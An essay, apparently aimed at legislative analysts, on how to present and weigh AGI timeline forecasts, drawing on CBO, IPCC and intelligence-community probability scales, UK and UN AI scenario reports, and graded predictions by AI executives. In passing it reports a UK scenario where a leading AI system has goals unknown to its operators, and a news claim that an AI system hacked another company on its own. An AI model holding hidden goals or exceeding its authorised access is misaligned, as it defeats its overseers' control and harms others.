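The width of a range should affect how far a forecast changes someone's mind. Suppose a staffer expects AGI in about 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years, and then reads a forecast of 2030. If both sets of uncertainty follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives:

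new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (forecast − old estimate)

*k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *f*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of her own estimate and *f* is that of the forecast. If *f* is five years, *k* is 100/125, or 0.8, and she should move her estimate 12 years earlier, to 2033. If *f* is 20 years, *k* is only 0.2, and she should move it three years earlier, to 2042. If an analyst prints only "2030", she can't tell how far to move.

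Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how well officials take account of confidence intervals. They recruited policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and analysed answers from 378 people. Participants gave probabilities for the possible effects of a cash-transfer or school-meals programme, then saw two hypothetical study results and gave their probabilities again. The results had narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

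The study's participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. A 95% interval based on their final beliefs would have been 31% narrower than Bayes' rule implied, so they were more certain than the evidence justified. They also changed their beliefs more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse. It is unclear how this second bias would affect the way people read AGI forecasts, because they disagree about whether early AGI would be good news.

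Expertise didn't reduce either bias much. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between researchers and policymakers, although the policymakers knew less about the programmes and began more certain. The policymakers included programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, who may brief senior officials too busy to read research. That makes them more like legislative staff than most experimental subjects are, but only about a fifth of the people recruited were policymakers, and the study was about aid.

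Participants took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of equivalent confidence intervals. In a separate exercise on temperature, people responded more to new information when they also saw the range containing the middle half of the values. An analyst could easily report that range for a set of AGI forecasts. Reporting sample sizes is riskier, because forecasters who have read the same company announcements don't give independent estimates, so "a survey of 1,000 experts" could make a date look much more precise than it is.

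### When the only date comes from a company executive

An analyst can avoid all these difficulties by giving no date, as CRS's AI overviews have done since 2021. But lawmakers also hear forecasts directly from company executives. In July 2023, hours after announcing his AI company xAI, Musk spoke publicly online with Representatives Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*, he said he would be surprised if "digital superintelligence" did not exist in roughly five or six years. He defined it as AI "smarter than any human, at anything".

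The following week Gallagher chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on military AI. According to the official House transcript, Khanna told the witnesses that Musk had said AGI was five to six years away. He said the timeline had surprised him and asked for theirs. Musk's forecast was for AI smarter than everyone at everything, which is a higher standard than AGI, so Khanna had attached the date to a less demanding milestone.

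Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, replied that AGI was "an ill-defined concept" and that predicting its arrival was often a distraction. Klon Kitchen, of the American Enterprise Institute, called Musk's timeline "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, agreed with Kitchen and added that AGI was "obviously not in 5 years".

Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* reported that all three experts expected AGI to take longer than Musk had predicted. The transcript supports this for Kitchen and Mahmoudian, but Wang gave no view on when AGI would arrive. None of the three offered another date, and Kitchen's and Mahmoudian's answers were compatible with AGI in 2030 or in 2100. When the subject changed, Musk's "5 to 6 years" was still the only number that members had heard. Others on the subcommittee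 had also heard Musk's prediction. Representative Matt Gaetz had told the same hearing that listening to Musk's conversation was "the smartest hour I ever spent".

CRS's new overview of AI, published the next month, had no estimate for AGI, so a staffer who wanted to check Musk's date would have had to look in older CRS reports or outside CRS.

If the staffer who expected AGI in 2045 trusts a forecast of 2030 as much as her own estimate, she moves her estimate halfway, to about 2037. An equally good, independent forecast of 2045 would then bring her back to 2040. But if an analyst had persuaded her at the start that the 2030 forecast had a standard deviation of 20 years, she would have moved only to 2042. Explaining how unreliable a prominent date is can therefore reduce its influence more than adding a rival forecast. However, Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that many readers would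 not discount the date enough.

The argument for leaving out Musk's "5 to 6 years" is that it is plainly his opinion at a hearing, but would gain some of CRS's credibility in a report. It would also have gone out of date quickly, since Musk had replaced it with a much earlier date by the following April. Wang's point about distraction was also reasonable, because he was urging the Pentagon to store its data centrally and test its AI systems, which made sense regardless of when AGI might arrive.

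Dates may also matter less than both sides of this argument assume. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Some read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates also had little effect on when people expected the losses.

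If members of Congress react in the same way, Musk's number did little harm, and a better one from CRS would not have helped much. But members decide what to investigate and which bills to advance, and Khanna took the date seriously enough to ask three witnesses about it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured what Brazilian municipal officials would pay to learn research findings, and Vivalt and Coville conclude from that work that policymakers value such evidence. A lawmaker who wants a date and gets none from CRS will probably use whichever one he has heard.

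Analysts do better to leave out AGI dates when readers have not already heard one, or when their decision would be the same whenever AGI arrived. An AGI forecast in CRS's July 2026 briefing on the cybersecurity order, for example, would have started an argument without helping anyone understand the order. But once a prominent date is circulating and lawmakers are deciding something that depends on timing, such as how soon to license AI developers, analysts do better to address it, because leaving out a weak forecast won't remove it from the debate. In August 2023 CRS could have written that Musk was predicting superintelligence within five or six years, and that its own 2021 overview had reported that most analysts thought even general AI was unlikely before 2031. That would have given members a second date to compare with Musk's while lending his little authority.

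## How do other neutral bodies put numbers on contested futures?

The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) already gives Congress numerical forecasts of the economy and the federal budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies also state how likely they think their disputed judgements are to be right. Neutrality therefore doesn't rule out numbers. But the reports on AI that the UK government and a UN panel published in the summer of 2026 don't estimate how likely AGI is by any date.

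### CBO: a central number and a band around it

CBO starts by assuming that current laws will stay in place and that any changes already scheduled in them will take effect. For example, CBO (2025) assumed that the limit on deductions for state and local taxes would fall from $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029. The assumption will often prove false, but it means CBO does not have to predict which party will win the next legislative dispute. CBO then forecasts the economy and uses the results mainly to project the budget ten years ahead and to analyse bills.

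In February, CBO (2026) projected that the economy would grow by 2.2% in 2026, after adjusting for inflation. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a roughly two-thirds chance of growth between 0.5% and 3.9%. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, readers can calculate from this range that the economy has about a 10% chance of shrinking. CBO also compares its forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve and more than 40 private-sector economists, so lawmakers can see whether CBO is an outlier.

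CBO's economic projections become more uncertain further into the future. CBO gives a range for average annual growth in nominal GDP from the end of 2024, with a two-thirds chance that actual growth will fall within it. Nominal GDP at the end of 2026 would be about 4% larger at the top of the range than at the bottom. By the end of 2036, the gap would be about 32%.

CBO also evaluates the accuracy of its own estimates, and CBO (2026) lists this among its activities for 2025. If its bands are well calibrated, about two-thirds of yearly outcomes should fall inside them. CBO can check this against decades of old forecasts, but nobody has a comparable record for AGI.

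#### What CBO has written about AI

CBO published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, in December 2024. The House Budget Committee (2024), which requested the report, described the analysis as qualitative. CBO said the size, timing and even direction of AI's effects on the budget were uncertain.

Fourteen months later, CBO projected that AI would make US output 1% higher by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) gives the same estimate as about a tenth of a percentage point a year. CBO (2026) attributes the gain to wider use of generative AI, an estimate it could make without saying when AGI would arrive. Still, an extra 1% in ten years would be hard to reconcile with AI that does most paid work by 2030.

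CBO's estimate of AI's share of economic growth will also be hard to check. Statisticians can test the overall growth forecast by measuring output in 2036, but nobody will observe what output would have been without AI.

Publishing numbers has exposed CBO to selective use. The Irish Times column *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (August 2025) argued that the White House economic team believed in an optimistic AI scenario from CBO and expected AI and deregulation to raise growth and reduce debt. CBO's central estimate the following February was much less helpful to the White House, which was using an expected AI productivity boost to argue for lower interest rates. Each side could quote the CBO figure it preferred, but a reader with both figures could also tell which one was CBO's central estimate.

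Douglas Elmendorf, CBO's director from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would assume a larger boost than CBO does, though he doubts that anyone can know. He had just co-written *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which analyses four long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner say AI will "probably" bring major economic changes but call their timing and magnitude highly uncertain. Elmendorf also said he had seen no sign that Congress was grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, so CBO's number had apparently not been enough to start that discussion.

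CBO also uses scenarios, to show how errors in its economic forecast would affect deficits. In April, CBO (2026) found that each of four departures from its forecast would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion over ten years. A lawmaker can use these figures without knowing how likely each case is, because even the worst changes the total by less than 2%. Scenarios for AGI differ from each other far more, so it matters more how likely each one is.

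### The climate panel: how likely, and how well supported?

The IPCC reviews published climate research for governments. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, its authors first judge the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence agrees (low, medium or high). They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the research supports a probability, they also choose a likelihood word with a fixed numerical meaning. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance, and "very likely" at least 90%.

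Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well the evidence supports that estimate. An author could give an event a 30% chance with high confidence because many independent studies support the figure, or with low confidence because the figure comes from a single survey. Low confidence means that the estimate could easily change, not that the event is improbable.

For example, the panel estimates climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 it gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but no best estimate, explaining that different lines of evidence disagreed on the value. By contrast, CRS gave no reason when it dropped its estimate for general AI. In 2021, with more evidence, the panel gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. Its range halved as knowledge improved, unlike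 the span between the earliest and latest AGI forecasts.

In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects future warming separately for each of several emissions scenarios. It does not forecast what governments will do or say how likely each scenario is. In a middle scenario, average temperatures in the last two decades of this century are very likely to be 2.1 to 3.5°C above the 1850–1900 level. In the highest scenario, the very likely range is 3.3 to 5.7°C. These probabilities cover uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions, and readers have to decide which scenario to expect.

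### Intelligence analysts: one scale, and reasons for confidence

US intelligence agencies learned early that people can use the same probability words to mean very different odds. In 1951 they told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

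Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, now gives seven bands of probability and the words for each. Analysts must also explain the basis for their uncertainty, such as the quality of their sources or gaps in what they know, and say when a judgement has changed and why. The directive also requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations, and evidently treats stating a probability as consistent with that requirement.

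| Word | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The two scales define the same words differently. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. In 2021 CRS called general AI "unlikely" for at least a decade, which would have meant a 20% to 45% chance under Directive 203 and anything up to 33% under the IPCC's scale. CRS could have given Congress a more precise forecast by using either scale and saying which one.

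U.S. intelligence agencies applied this approach to a bitterly political question in an unclassified August 2021 summary on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an infected animal, citing signs that Chinese officials had no advance knowledge of the virus. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident, citing the inherent risk of laboratory work on coronaviruses. Analysts at three other agencies could not choose between the two explanations without more information.

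Readers could therefore see how many agencies held each view, how firmly and why, which is more than CRS told them about its "industry observers" and "critics". The summary was an imperfect model because it gave no percentages and combined confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which the directive prohibits because readers confuse the two. It also concerned a past event, although the decisive evidence was missing.

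### Do readers understand the words?

A published scale helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed significantly from the panel's definitions, even among those who could look the definitions up. Answers were closer when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

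*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers who saw only words such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers closer to the panel's meaning and helped them tell the words apart, although many still misinterpreted them.

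This tendency matters for the earliest AGI dates. Suppose an analyst thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within two years and calls it "very unlikely". If her readers behave like those in the experiments, many will picture a much higher chance, and the company executive's forecast will seem more plausible than she meant. She could make her meaning clearer by adding two words, "about 5%". The experiments used sentences about climate, so the size of the error may differ for AI, but "very unlikely" is just as ambiguous there.

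### Three reports on the future of AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that progress to 2030 could range from a plateau to rapid acceleration, which is consistent with almost any outcome. The report warns lawmakers against planning for a single future, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend preparing for each one.

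#### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers much more detail. The office advises UK ministers, and it wrote the scenarios with a government department and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. Its method dates from 2023 and involved more than 70 experts:

1. The office chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it.
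2. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030. Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.
3. It tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense together, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five most diverse and informative, and the office turned these into stories.

For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a separate, sixth factor, scored each factor from 1 to 5 and rewrote all the scenarios. It left any new UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them, much as CBO leaves out new laws.

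"Slow Burn" has the weakest AI and little disruption. Progress slows after 2028, and skilled people remain better than AI at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. In "Take-Off", AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks "from 2029 onwards", and the leading system has goals that its operators don't know about. The office scores Take-Off 5 for capability and 1 for security.

The office says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. It argues that under deep uncertainty, calculating probabilities will not show which future will occur, and that officials should look for policies that would work in several. This is a good reason to test plans against scenarios but a weaker one for leaving out probabilities altogether, because a department with a limited budget still has to decide which futures to prepare for most.

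The scenarios come without probabilities, so readers may supply their own, and can easily do so badly. The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. "Take-Off" meets that definition by 2030, and so do "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Elsewhere the office cites a stricter definition, a system that can do any cognitive task a person can, and only "Take-Off" comes close to that. A reader who treated the five scenarios as equally likely would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60% under the first definition and 20% under the second. Neither figure is a forecast, because experts picked the original scenarios for their variety.

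The Department of Health and Social Care tested its strategy against three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and set aside the two in which progress slows. It treated high AI capability "as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". That may be sensible for a stress test, where the aim is to find out what would fail. But if the department carried the assumption into ordinary planning, it would be acting as if a slowdown had no chance of happening, which the Government Office for Science never said.

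The office also makes some probability judgements in passing. It writes, without giving percentages, that by 2030 AI systems "will likely" operate even more autonomously, and that systems approaching human-level performance are "likely to emerge" in certain key domains within the next few years. It advises policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, because nobody agrees on a precise definition and AI could transform society well before anyone reaches it.

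#### The UN panel: numbers for the economy, none for AGI

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from 40 experts with a scientific, non-political mandate. They define balance as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which is closer to weighing evidence than to giving each side equal space.

The panel is vaguer about timing than the UK office, however. It sorts future developments into short, medium and long term without giving years for any of them. It places early AI agents that handle real-world tasks in the short term, networks of cooperating agents in the medium term, and self-improving agents in the long term.

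The panel does extend one trend, noting that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, it says, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Its own figures would support a more exact forecast. The Government Office for Science put the length at 12 hours in February 2026. At the panel's rate, systems would reach tasks that take a 40-hour working week after about 1.7 doublings, or 7 to 12 months. They would reach tasks that take a month, or about 160 hours, in 15 to 26 months, between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Readers could check these dates, though they depend on the trend continuing and concern software tasks rather than AGI.

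The United Nations panel is far more precise about economic effects. It reports that forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more. Cautious forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Alongside these extremes, the panel gives the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters, which is about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

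This usefully combines a range, a middle value and a condition, although the panel seems to have mislabelled the middle value. The main text describes 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include growth from all causes. A lawmaker who compared it with CBO's estimate of a tenth of a percentage point could wrongly conclude that the survey's respondents expected twelve times as much from AI as CBO did.

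According to the same footnote, most of the experts' disagreement remains after they assume the same rate of AI progress. They differ mainly on how labour markets would absorb AI. Even a perfect forecast of AGI's arrival would therefore leave much of the argument about jobs and growth unsettled.

### What could a legislative analyst borrow?

CBO's uncertainty bands transfer least well to AGI forecasts. They describe quantities that statisticians have measured for decades, and CBO can compare its old forecasts with the results. A two-thirds band around an AGI date would look just as rigorous with no such record behind it. CBO also has to produce a number, because Congress can't write a budget without one. CRS has a duty to estimate the probable results of bills, but no committee depends on it for an AGI date.

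The climate panel has advantages that a lone analyst at CRS or POST can't copy. More than 200 scientists wrote the 2021 report on the physical science, and governments approved its summary line by line, which makes it harder for those governments to call the result partisan later. The scientists were also estimating a quantity with an exact definition. An analyst writing about AGI has to choose a definition first, and the UK scenarios show how much can depend on that choice.

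Intelligence analysts are the best answer to the objection that AGI has no past cases. They routinely judge unprecedented events with poor evidence, sometimes in small teams, and their directive still calls for a probability and an explanation. They write mainly for the executive branch, often in secret, while a CRS report reaches both parties at once. That makes a probability politically riskier to publish but no harder to estimate.

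Conditional forecasts work well across different subjects. CBO assumes current law, the climate panel assumes a level of emissions, and the UN panel reports what experts expect if AI advances rapidly. An analyst could likewise report what follows if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, and leave readers to judge whether it will. The condition should be observable. A forecast that depends on "if progress continues" would be nearly as hard to check as one with no date, because the phrase could mean almost anything.

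Analysts can also take probabilities from surveys instead of producing their own. The UN panel took its productivity figure from a survey and identified it as the respondents' median, so its members did not have to agree on a number. Experts have also been surveyed on AGI timing, though each survey has its own definition and flaws. Without a model or a large team, an analyst could report one of these surveys with its date, its definition and a low level of confidence, which would give Congress more information than "the timing is uncertain".

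## Can an analyst weigh one forecast above another without taking sides?

An analyst can weigh one forecast above another without taking sides if she applies the same tests to every forecaster and does not say what the legislature should do about the result. The law forbids partisan bias at CRS, and POST's board reflects party strength. Neither rule requires an analyst to treat every factual claim as equally well supported.

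An analyst has good reason to present the main positions on licensing AI developers evenly, because that choice depends partly on values. But whether AI was writing 90% of code by September 2025 is a matter of counting. If the counts suggested it wasn't and she still gave both answers equal space, she would be helping whoever had predicted that it would be.

Factual findings can still help one side. Lawmakers may cite early AGI dates to support urgent regulation or late ones to oppose any regulation, so any judgement about the dates will displease some of them. CRS accepted that risk in 2006, when its analysts called it "unlikely" that Congress had authorized the Bush administration's surveillance programme. An analyst can check whether she is taking sides by asking if she would judge a forecast differently had someone on the other side of the debate made it with the same evidence.

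### Five tests for any forecaster

Five questions cover most of what an analyst can find out before a forecast comes due:

1. **Definition:** What exactly does the forecaster expect to happen?
2. **Resolution criteria:** Who or what will decide whether it happened, and by when?
3. **Method:** How did the forecaster arrive at the date?
4. **Record:** How did earlier forecasts by the same person or method turn out?
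5. **Interest:** What does the forecaster gain or lose if people believe the forecast?

Sceptics can pass or fail these tests as easily as company executives. In 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks from a published list by the end of the year. Jessica Taylor judged him correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of such forecasts. Marcus also predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, but that forecast is harder to judge because people can disagree about what counts as "very little".

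*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's response to the *AI 2027* scenario, has a similar weakness. The author registered the predictions publicly and gave reasons for them, which helps with the test of method. But it predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scariness already present in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI said its AI system had hacked into another AI company on its own, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Many people would call that scary, but the author could disagree without contradicting the prediction.

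Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI are strong on definition and method but weak on resolution criteria. He did once give a probability, saying in March 2025 that he had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). That forecast runs out in March 2029 and will be easier to score than the "decent chance" he offered in January 2026.

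Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters in a forecast of AGI by 2040, but it is as long as the entire period covered by a forecast of powerful AI within one to two years.

### Company executives' predictions that have come due

Amodei made his best-known short-range prediction, about programming, at the same event in March 2025. He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

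Amodei used the word "may" in his twelve-month prediction, so no outcome could prove it wrong. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left out "may" and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. His 90% prediction had a firm deadline in September 2025, but he did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

The prediction seems to have failed for the software industry as a whole. After the deadline, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but both figures are far below the predicted 90%.

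Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction. In October 2025, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from an AI safety organisation, disputes his claim. It estimates that AI was then writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If scripts that people run only once also count, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't easily check these estimates.

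Anthropic's later figures suggest that it did reach 90%, up to a year late. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads its coding product, claimed "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure in June, which was more than 80% of merged code, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic put the share of code contributions at more than 90% for September 2026. That was 18 months after the prediction, and Amodei's outer limit was six.

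Even the September figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic did not define a "contribution" in the filing or say how much AI-written code goes into use without human changes, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The company also acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

Anthropic's engineers now contribute more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but useful work has probably grown much less. METR (2026) suggests that AI code might be more than twice as wordy as human code, and that much of it might be worth only 5% to 20% as much. It also notes that Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research "well short of" double. Amodei's prediction missed its deadline both for the industry and for merged code at Anthropic. It later came true at Anthropic, but on a measure that is weak evidence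 of how close AGI is.

Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was also wrong. Taylor calls it "mostly false", though she adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", so the deadline for this forecast is 31 December 2026.

Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is harder to score. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists it as a miss. But the AI Futures Project had made a similar prediction, that AI systems would "function more like employees" in 2025. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), called that passage "fairly accurate" and cited the rapid growth of a coding agent's revenue. Both verdicts are defensible because no one fixed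 the criteria in advance.

These misses don't give an error rate for company executives. By September 2026, the ledger had marked four of its five settled forecasts as wrong, but it tracks "the loudest public predictions". Taylor warns that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to already expect impressive progress.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Cautious forecasters have made large errors too. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score any AI model would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, at least four years earlier than the median expert expected.

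A reader commented under the article that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median expert had in effect expected about two. An error of three problems on one small test wouldn't show much, but the institute had found the same pattern before.

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI questions, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Over all 38 questions settled so far, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

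Other forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Epoch AI helped analyse 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median forecast was too high on one coding benchmark (88%, against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62%, against 82%). The respondents expected AGI unusually early, with half predicting that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, but they still underestimated how fast the industry would grow. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

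People who expected AGI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was likewise almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. An analyst can reasonably distrust a particular forecaster with a poor record, but these results give her little reason to favor either early or late AGI dates.

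The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group averaged its 15 measurable predictions by category, because seven of them were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group chose the method that made its scenario look worse, so it probably didn't choose out of self-interest.

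At 65% of the predicted pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of during 2027. But one of the graders explained in an exchange on Second Thoughts that one of the lowest grades, for how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from the group changing its mind about how large the speed-up already was in early 2025, rather than from slow progress.

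Nobody can score Metaculus's AGI forecast yet, but its changes are informative. The median date moved about 39 years earlier between 2020 and late 2024, which suggests that the earlier forecasters were much too confident of a long wait or that the later ones overreacted. The date has since moved slightly later, but the expected wait has hardly changed. It was six to seven years in late 2024 and just over six in July 2026. When a year passes without AGI, forecasters should usually move their dates somewhat later, because they had given AGI some chance of arriving that year.

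### How to score a record

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
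| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same for everyone, so a forecaster can expect her best score by giving her honest estimate of *q*. In this example, the two forecasters have the same expected score, 0.33, when the true chance is 60%. The one who says 90% does better on average if the chance is higher, and the one who says 30% does better if it is lower. On a single event, the worse forecast can easily get the better score. If the true chance were 30%, this would happen three times in ten, with the forecaster who said 90% scoring better.

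The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Another weakness is that the resolution criteria let OpenAI decide the outcomes itself.

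On the mathematics olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast scores 0.84. Amodei gave no probability for his prediction about 90% of code, but Redwood Research suggests reading it as a roughly 65% chance within six months. That scores 0.12 if the prediction came true and 0.42 if it failed, which depends on what counts as code. Even 0.42 is much better than the superforecasters' score on the olympiad. If Musk's "for sure" means 100%, his forecast will score 1 unless superintelligence arrives by the end of 2026.

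Scores are hard to compare when people answer different questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Scores also differ little among forecasters who all consider an event unlikely, unless it happens. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance. Both groups will score below 0.01 if he doesn't, but if he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83.

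### Who gains from early dates, and who from late ones?

An AI developer can raise money more easily if investors think AGI is near, and lawmakers may treat its requests as more urgent. Anthropic published its 90% figure while preparing to sell shares, and Infobae cites another outlet's point that publishing the number also promotes the company's coding product. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress but also a reason to be accurate, because its plan for reducing catastrophic risks depends partly on people trusting what it says about AI's capabilities.

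Redwood trusts precise statements in Anthropic's formal safety documents more than Amodei's offhand remarks, because more people and procedures guard against false statements in the documents. An analyst could apply the same rule to any company. A stock-market filing deserves more trust than a social media post, since a company can be sued over false statements in the filing.

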